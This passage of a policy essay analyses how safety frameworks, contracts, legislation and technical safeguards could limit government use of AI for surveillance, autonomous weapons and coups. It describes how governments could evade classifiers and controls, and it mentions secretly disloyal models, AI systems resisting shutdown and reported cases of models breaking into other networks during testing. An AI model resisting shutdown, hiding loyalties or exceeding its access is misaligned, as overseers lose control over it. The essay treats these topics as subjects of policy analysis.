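There are good reasons to reject that claim. A framework isn't defective just because it leaves out a risk it wasn't written to address. People who work on AI risk often divide it up, and not only inside companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition also covered privacy, bias and copyright, and the new one is meant to complement other assessments of such concerns.

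However, this division of labour works only if something else covers the harms that the framework leaves out. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe mainly to its usage policy, which is reasonable for an ordinary customer. When a government's contract has replaced the ban on surveillance, the framework relies on a rule that no longer applies to that government.

That seems to be the best case for calling the gap a defect, but on that argument the defect is in the exception rather than the framework. A developer could correct it by writing new limits into the contract, without changing its framework. Many people would object to that solution too, because they don't think a company should set these limits.

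### Should companies limit governments?

The usual argument against company limits is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued on this basis that Anthropic's position undermined civilian control of the military. It noted that radar, jet engines and GPS had all come from private industry without "corporate veto power over military use". Courts also have advantages over companies because they can hear both sides, compel evidence and bind an agency that disagrees with them.

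Gantt (2026) makes the most careful version of this case in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, written while he was a law student at Harvard. He agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines but calls the company's conditions "reverse regulation". His main objection is that Anthropic's leaders were deciding for almost 350 million Americans what the military may do with an important technology. Their decision might be a good one, but Americans had no way to hold them accountable for it.

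Gantt also thinks such limits are fragile. A new chief executive or board could quietly revise them, and the public share sale that Anthropic filed for in June 2026 would bring in shareholders with little interest in an expensive principle. He cites the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework as evidence that its voluntary commitments do not last.

Gantt's most original point is that a good contract can keep a good law from being passed. He argues that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted the red lines, nobody would have protested, no legislator would have held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI. He compares this with the 1970s, when the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. The public was outraged, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

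This history supports Gantt only in part. The public has to find out about a secret programme before it can object, which may take years. Gantt also mentions that Congress amended the act in 2008, after more surveillance by the National Security Agency came to light. Those amendments gave the agency broad authority to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, so exposure led to a law both times, but not always to a stricter one.

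The simplest reply is that a company can decline to sell something without governing anybody. In *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, the economist Henderson argues that Anthropic only stated its own limits and that the Pentagon was free to find another supplier, which it did. He adds that nobody elects the people who join the military either.

The comparison works well for a refusal to sell but less well for conditions within a contract, since a soldier who has enlisted cannot pick which lawful orders to follow. But the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's conditions when it first bought access to Claude. Astral Codex Ten makes this point and concludes that a department that doesn't want to be restricted should not sign such contracts.

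The comparison with radar also has a weakness. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, an article from a foreign policy think tank, explains that the Pentagon historically either built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production. Frontier AI companies develop their models mainly for other customers and have their own policies. This may be a reason for the government to build its own models, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell on the government's preferred terms.

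#### Outdated law

Letting elected governments set the limits works best when they have considered the question, and Amodei complained that surveillance law has not kept up with AI.

This is a strong reply for surveillance, because lawmakers wrote many of the rules when nobody could analyse everyone's data at once, but it isn't decisive. Anthropic also noted that members of both parties in Congress oppose the government's warrantless purchases of Americans' records, so Congress knows about the purchases and still hasn't banned them. That could be because Congress works slowly, or because a majority thinks the purchases are worth it. A company isn't well placed to tell which, and it has an obvious temptation to treat any law it dislikes as outdated.

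The reply is weaker for autonomous weapons. The military has long had a written policy on them, so the lack of a ban is more likely to be deliberate.

#### Secrecy

A court can stop a programme only if someone can challenge it. Astral Codex Ten argues that Anthropic could not wait for an illegal request and then sue, because the details would probably be too highly classified for the company to mention.

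But secrecy weakens contracts too. The same post concedes in a footnote that the Pentagon might sign a contract banning mass surveillance and order the surveillance anyway, and that lawsuits over classified actions are difficult. Gantt agrees, and doubts that judges would order a sitting president to stop using AI in military operations. So secrecy is a weak reason to prefer a company's contract to a statute. It is a better reason to want safeguards, since a model can refuse a request that no outsider will hear about.

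#### Governments that break the law

"Any lawful use" offers little protection against officials who ignore the law. Astral Codex Ten makes the sweeping charge that the current Pentagon has done so from the start. The concern doesn't depend on that charge, because the Church Committee's findings give reason to worry about what agencies will do in secret, whichever party is in power.

Officials who would break a statute would presumably break a contract as well, but they may still need the developer's help. If the model runs on computers that the developer controls, the developer's engineers can stop the service, and they may be more willing to do so if the contract clearly forbids what they have seen. They can't stop it this way if the government runs its own copy.

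The Internet Governance Project defends a larger role for companies on other grounds, arguing that they understand their own systems best and often notice risks first. But it also thinks that a company can't hold out against the government alone when a competitor is willing to accommodate it, and that companies therefore need legal protection from retaliation.

The opposing case seems broadly right that legislatures and courts should have the final say. Anthropic would have trouble disagreeing, since it complained about gaps in the law. Sanders and Schneier, who regard Anthropic's stand as mostly posturing, also want new legal restrictions if the public finds these military uses unacceptable. The disagreement is about what a developer should do until such laws exist. Gantt's worry that private limits could displace legislation counts against them in that period, but he doesn't show that this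 loss would outweigh the protection they give, and the Anthropic dispute drew attention to the issue instead of hiding it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the rules to four possible government uses. The usage policy column assumes standard terms, before any government exception.

| Case | Safety framework | Usage policy | "Any lawful use" | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state biological weapons programme | Covers the model's ability, mostly with smaller groups in mind | Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI forbid it | Forbids it | Classifiers should block it, unless the staff have exemptions |
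| Help with an unlawful seizure of power | Covers propaganda and perhaps the gravest consequences | Forbids parts of it, such as tracking opponents | Forbids it, but the plotters may control the legal advice | The model may refuse, though government versions may follow different rules |
| A fully autonomous weapon | Covers at most a weapon that acts outside its orders | Anthropic forbids it; OpenAI may allow it within limits that people set | Allows it unless a law or binding policy requires human control | Refusals or cloud-only operation may get in the way |
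| Target recommendations that a person approves | Does not cover them | Anthropic forbids them; OpenAI may allow them | Allows them if the strike is lawful | Commercial versions may refuse; a military version would have to answer |

The rules overlap most for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them, US law makes it a crime to develop them, and developers have both thresholds and classifiers for them. Even so, the frameworks mainly address actors weaker than states. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices and attacks by "non-state actors". Google's threshold covers help to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic wrote its threshold for novel weapons with a team in mind that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but this is not among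 its four current thresholds.

This focus often makes no difference in practice, because once a model reaches a threshold, the classifier blocks state scientists and lone terrorists alike. It matters when a developer considers an exemption. One safeguard OpenAI accepts is the claim that the people with access won't use the model in a way that presents the associated risk "under our threat model". At the High threshold that risk is terrorism by non-state actors, so a government laboratory could satisfy the wording almost by definition. OpenAI would surely see the problem if it knew the laboratory was making weapons, and its Critical threshold isn't limited to non-state actors. Google also treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky, and a secret laboratory's deployment would be both.

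The law has a similar weakness. The convention allows work for protective purposes, so officials could describe an experiment to make a pathogen more contagious as biodefence. A developer that believed them might grant the exemption under its framework, adjust the usage terms and turn off the classifier. Three of the four protections would then fail because of the same false statement.

Suppose a president tries to seize power by refusing to leave after losing an election. Officials use a model to draft emergency decrees, choose loyal officers for key posts, locate opposition legislators and fill social media with messages of support. OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation covers the messages, but none of the frameworks has a threshold for the other uses. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which might cover a coup in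 a nuclear-armed country. However, no test would detect a model's ability to help with one.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing this kind of danger in a recommendation about AI companies. It thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that malicious insiders could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. The developer would need an internal usage policy that even its chief executive could not get around. Anthropic doesn't recommend a comparable restriction on a head of government.

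An unlawful seizure of power is not a lawful use, but while it is happening, the president's own lawyers may declare the decrees valid, and a court might not rule until after the arrests. Safeguards would work immediately, but the model would have to recognise the plot, even though drafting a decree or comparing officers' records is ordinary government work. The version the government uses would also have to keep the model's refusals, and Anthropic's constitution may not apply to Claude Gov.

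People disagree even about whether fully autonomous weapons exist. The Internet Governance Project writes that no weapon can yet decide to kill without any human involvement. Sanders and Schneier describe the Phalanx, a shipboard gun from the 1980s that shoots down missiles, as fully autonomous. They also say that today's drones can find and attack targets without direct human intervention. The definition affects what a ban would prohibit. If the Phalanx counts, a developer that forbids using its model in fully autonomous weapons also forbids using it in a defensive gun that has to fire faster than a person can react.

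No framework covers such a weapon if it works as intended. If the contract has replaced the usage policy, and no law or binding policy requires human control, then only safeguards remain, and the developer may have agreed to loosen those too.

Target recommendations have the least protection of the four, though they look safer because a person approves each one. No framework covers them, a government exception can remove the usage policy's ban, and the product is useless if the model refuses to make them. The remaining limits are the laws of war and the military's own procedures.

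Human approval may also provide less oversight than it seems to. The Internet Governance Project warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment, and notes that police departments have arrested the wrong people after relying too heavily on facial recognition. If a model recommends 240 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, the officer has two minutes to review the evidence and decide on each. Even if the officer approves all 240, a person has made every decision, and none of the developers' published rules sets a minimum standard for how carefully that person must review them.

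## Proposals for rules that would cover state use

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to limit what governments do with the models they buy. Developers could add government misuse to their safety frameworks or insist on stronger contracts. Congress could restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. Developers could also build limits into the models or the computers that run them. Each proposal has a different weakness if the government opposes the limit.

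| Remedy | What it would require | Whom it would bind | Who could check it | How a government could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State misuse in safety frameworks | A trigger based on use, and information from the customer | The developer | The developer, and any outside reviewers it admits | Withhold the information or choose another supplier |
| Stronger contracts | Clear definitions, audit rights and a public list of exceptions | The parties that sign | Auditors with security clearances | Refuse the terms, or buy through a contractor |
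| Legislation | An act of Congress | The agencies that the law names | Congress, and sometimes the courts | Interpret the law narrowly in secret, use a waiver, or give the work to another agency |
| Limits in models or hosting | Classifiers, logs and a developer that controls the computers | Anyone using that copy of the model | Mostly the developer | Run a different model on its own computers |

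### State misuse in safety frameworks

The most detailed proposal is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. The AI it covers would outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Forethought worries that AI systems could take over that work and obey only the person at the top. Someone could also build secret loyalties into the systems, or a few people could keep the strongest models for themselves.

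Forethought wants developers to include rules against helping with coups in their model specs and government contracts. It also wants them to assess how likely an AI-assisted coup is and publish redacted versions of the assessments. Anthropic could include these assessments in its Risk Reports without changing its framework.

A capability threshold could cover part of the danger. A developer can test whether a model can design weapons without a large staff or hack into an army's drones, because the answer doesn't depend on who is using the model. Existing thresholds for hacking and automated research overlap with these abilities.

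Deciding what to do once a model reaches the threshold is harder. The usual protection is to restrict the dangerous ability to trusted users, but in a coup the trusted user may be the threat. Forethought proposes dividing control so that no single person can command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, possibly with a judge able to block them. A developer can make this a condition of sale, but only the government can organise its chain of command this way.

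Surveillance needs a different kind of trigger, because every capable model can already read and match records. A developer could, for example, promise a review whenever a government customer used its models on records about more than a million identifiable people in a month. The programme of files on 300 million residents would trigger a review almost immediately. A tax office would trigger one too, so the review would have to begin with questions about legal authority and access rather than a suspension. An agency could not practically avoid the trigger by slowing down, since covering 300 million people at a million a month would take 25 years. It could avoid review much more easily by using a classified network and not telling the developer how many people were in the records.

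Forethought acknowledges that misuse is hard to recognise. Some steps towards a coup resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and a pattern of misuse may appear only over many sessions. Forethought therefore recommends that developers keep logs and review them later, alongside information about each user's role and duties. Developers have the least access to such information on classified networks.

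Forethought's first rule is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help others break it. This is close to "any lawful use", except that both the model and the Pentagon's lawyers would judge what is lawful. Forethought recognises that a model may not know what to do when the parties to a dispute make contradictory legal claims, and that some steps towards a coup may be legal. The rule would also permit any surveillance that the law allows.

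A single document can cover both the risks from government uses of AI and the risks from AI systems themselves. In June 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment that listed weapons without meaningful human control and domestic surveillance alongside AI systems that resist shutdown (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The main objection to the framework remedy is that it depends on the company keeping its promise. A developer that added state misuse to its framework because the public demanded it could later drop it under pressure from the government. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections, but argues that doing so would have drawbacks for the leader and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. This seems plausible for coups, but it is less reassuring when an agency wants to expand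 a surveillance programme it considers legitimate.

### Stronger contracts

A contract could give the developer the information it needs to apply such a framework. But Tillipman argues that the United States already relies too heavily on "regulation by contract", in which individual deals settle questions that belong in public law.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. If OpenAI negotiates a good clause limiting surveillance, that clause doesn't apply when the Pentagon gives the same task to Grok. A statute would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used.

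A developer's rights also depend on how its model reaches the military. When a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its own software, the military's agreement may be with the contractor, and the developer's restrictions may be in a separate commercial agreement. The developer might then have to enforce its rules against the contractor, even if military staff broke them.

Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can also end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. Standard procurement rules protect contractors in return, but these AI deals probably fall outside them. Tillipman adds that the administration is cutting procurement rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what each company can negotiate.

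Even a clear right to terminate may not work in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

Better drafting could still solve some of the problems with existing contracts. A contract could define surveillance to include searching and profiling data that the government already holds, as well as foreseeable incidental results. Tillipman suggests that the contract could instead require special handling whenever such results appear. In the example of the command that profiles a foreign app's users and expects 500,000 Americans among them, the contract could require the command to lock every American's profile and record who asked to open it, even if it never intended to watch Americans.

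Audit rights would need an auditor independent of both sides. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute wants independent assessments because she doubts that developers should judge risks with life-or-death consequences. She points to recent disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during testing. An auditor with a security clearance could read the military's logs and report violations to the congressional defense committees.

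Developers could also publish a list of the bans they have lifted for each government customer. Anthropic's 2024 announcement did something like this for intelligence agencies, describing the permitted analysis and the remaining bans without revealing any operation. Some entries would be sensitive, but developers could give Congress those in a classified version.

The government's main objection to stronger contracts is that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Companies other than AI developers have prompted the same worry. Tech Policy Press described a provision in the previous year's defense bill that appeared to rebuff SpaceX and other firms hoping to own the Golden Dome missile defense system and license it to the Pentagon. Critics of that model feared that contractors could arbitrarily shut off or restrict a critical system.

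This objection applies strongly to giving a supplier an off switch, but only weakly to audits and published exceptions. An auditor can read every log without being able to stop an operation. Neither measure forbids a lawful use, so the Pentagon could accept both and comply with its "any lawful use" policy. A broader ban on surveillance would be harder to reconcile with that policy if it covered surveillance the Pentagon's lawyers consider legal. Contracts could therefore do more to reveal lawful but harmful uses than to prevent them.

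### Laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, emphasises that it is internal policy and not a statute. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must normally approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages, before formal development and before the military uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

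The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to control each shot. An officer can assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon, which may then find and attack targets by itself.

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report these decisions. Under the defense law for 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. An earlier law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These laws help Congress monitor the policy but do not prevent the Pentagon from changing it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. OpenAI's claim that its contract preserves the 2023 version could therefore soon matter in practice.

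#### Slotkin's bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would turn some of these limits into law. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgment and supervision.

The bill would also stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone in the country unless it has "an individualized, articulable legal basis" for doing so, wherever the data came from. This is much stricter than OpenAI's amended contract. It covers bought data and profiles built from data the Pentagon already has, and it applies whether or not the surveillance is intentional. The command with 50 million phones would need a legal basis for each person in the United States whom it profiled, and the same would apply to files on 300 million residents.

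The ban depends on where people are, not on their citizenship. It would protect a foreign student in Chicago, whom OpenAI's amendment may leave out, but not an American on holiday in Rome. A separate clause would ban using AI "solely" to monitor protests and other activities that the First Amendment protects. An agency could try to get around that word by adding a second purpose, such as traffic safety, though it would still need a legal basis for each person.

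The bill would let the secretary of defense waive the limit on autonomous weapons, but not the limits on surveillance or nuclear weapons. Each waiver could last up to a year, and the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The secretary would have to certify extraordinary circumstances and show that the weapon departs from the commander's intent no more often than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions.

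Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, the targeting system Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Under this comparison, an autonomous weapon with those results would fail, because its error rate would be 40% and the human rate 16%. But the bill measures errors against what the commander wanted, so a weapon that reliably carried out an unlawful order would count as accurate, and only the laws of war would prohibit that use.

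The bill contains no penalties and no special right to sue. It requires reports on weapons waivers but none on surveillance, so Congress might not find out about a violation. *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, showed no action by June beyond the bill's referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 17.

#### The other bills and the defense bill

Other senators proposed more oversight of AI that helps choose targets. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. According to Just Security, it would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks and require tests of these systems in settings with realistic numbers of civilians.

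Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) would require extra documentation and oversight for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including intelligence support for lethal targeting and "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring". But it would give the secretary of defense a role in designating such uses and allow delayed notice to Congress in some cases. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill.

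That annual bill is the most likely route for any of these proposals to become law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. It draws mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, whose language the Republican majority accepted. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an AI-enabled weapon, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The text also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

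According to Just Security, the Senate text would ban the same uses as Slotkin's bill but doesn't include her waiver. Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the rival bills. Basumallik and colleagues add that the text doesn't directly address the waiver already in Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether that waiver would remain in effect.

The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its directive and more discretion over what the update contains. The new policy's scope would still be fairly broad. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that it would have to cover AI for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation" as well as autonomous weapons.

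None of this was law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The two chambers still have to agree on a single text, which usually goes to a final vote in December or January.

#### The case against writing the limits into law

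A statute can be too rigid for technology that changes quickly, and Congress is slow to fix mistakes in the law. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. An expiry date would suit testing standards better than it would suit a ban on surveillance, since an administration that disliked the ban could wait for it to lapse.

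The Pentagon also insists that it already complies with the limits in Slotkin's bill, according to a news report on Newswav. If so, the surveillance ban would require it to change little, and Congress would be making the decision instead of a supplier. The Pentagon could still object to a legal test that its lawyers could no longer reinterpret, but preventing such reinterpretation is the main reason to pass one.

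Someone would have to check compliance. The Senate bill assigns weapons testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang notes that the office's proposed budget is two-thirds smaller this year. Congress has separately ordered an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but it isn't due until January 2028 and covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A very powerful surveillance tool used by a small team could fall below that threshold.

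Secrecy is a further problem. Laperruque recalls the 2001 Justice Department memos that justified warrantless mass surveillance and torture. The government treated them as law for years before withdrawing them as unsound. Slotkin's wording leaves less room for a similar legal opinion than the word "unconstrained" in OpenAI's contract, though a determined lawyer could still argue about what counts as an individual legal basis.

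### Limits in models and hosting

A technical limit can stop a request before anyone has to argue about the law. OpenAI presents its cloud-only military deployment as such a limit and says it supplies no model with its "guardrails off". The company also says it can "independently verify" that its red lines hold, meaning that it can check without relying on the Pentagon, but everyone else still has to rely on OpenAI.

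Outsiders can read the published contract clauses and test the commercial models, but they can't see which classifiers run on the classified network, how often those classifiers block a request, or whether OpenAI has ever found a violation. The released contract documents are too heavily redacted to reveal much about these points.

Forethought describes a technique that could help an auditor check whether the military is using the same model the auditor tested. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters, and store copies in several safe places. If an auditor with a clearance tested the model and later found that the one on the military's computers had the same fingerprint, the auditor would know that nobody had retrained it since the test. The developer could then publish the test results, such as how often the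 model agreed to list protesters for arrest. However, the auditor couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the classifiers around the model were still running or what people were asking it to do.

The classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose military users send 10 million requests a month, of which 100 break the contract. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If it blocked every flagged request, it would stop more than 100 permitted requests for each violation it stopped. If it only raised alerts, staff with clearances would have to read about 330 alerts a day, and the violations could go ahead before anyone reviewed them.

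This is the strongest practical argument against supplier vetoes, since one of the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests could come from a unit under attack. A developer could reduce the danger by blocking only a few clear categories, such as help with biological weapons, and sending doubtful surveillance requests to an auditor. That compromise seems sensible, but most surveillance would be checked only after it had happened.

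A government can also avoid the safeguards by using another model. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one developer's secretly disloyal model can't control a whole force. This is a good precaution, but it also lets an agency move a blocked task to a supplier with looser safeguards. Congress could prevent this by requiring the same safeguards on every supplier's models and on any model the military runs itself.

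### Uses that the remedies would still allow

Even if Congress passed Slotkin's ban and every developer enforced it, an American agency could still build files on 300 million people abroad. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Allied governments might object, but their citizens cannot vote out American officials, who can plausibly claim that foreign intelligence is their job. A developer could refuse this work under a broader usage policy, but the objection to supplier vetoes would be strongest in this case.

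Target recommendations would receive more scrutiny than they do now, but a person could still approve them too quickly. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, since fifty officers sharing the work could have spent 72 minutes on each target. But none of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. Congress could at least require the military to record how long each review took, since the Senate text already calls for records of target selection.

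A larger omission is that Slotkin's bill restricts only the Pentagon. It would not apply to the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, two of the agencies whose complaints about Anthropic's surveillance rules became public in 2025. Neither agency would need a waiver from the bill's ban to run the programme of files on residents.
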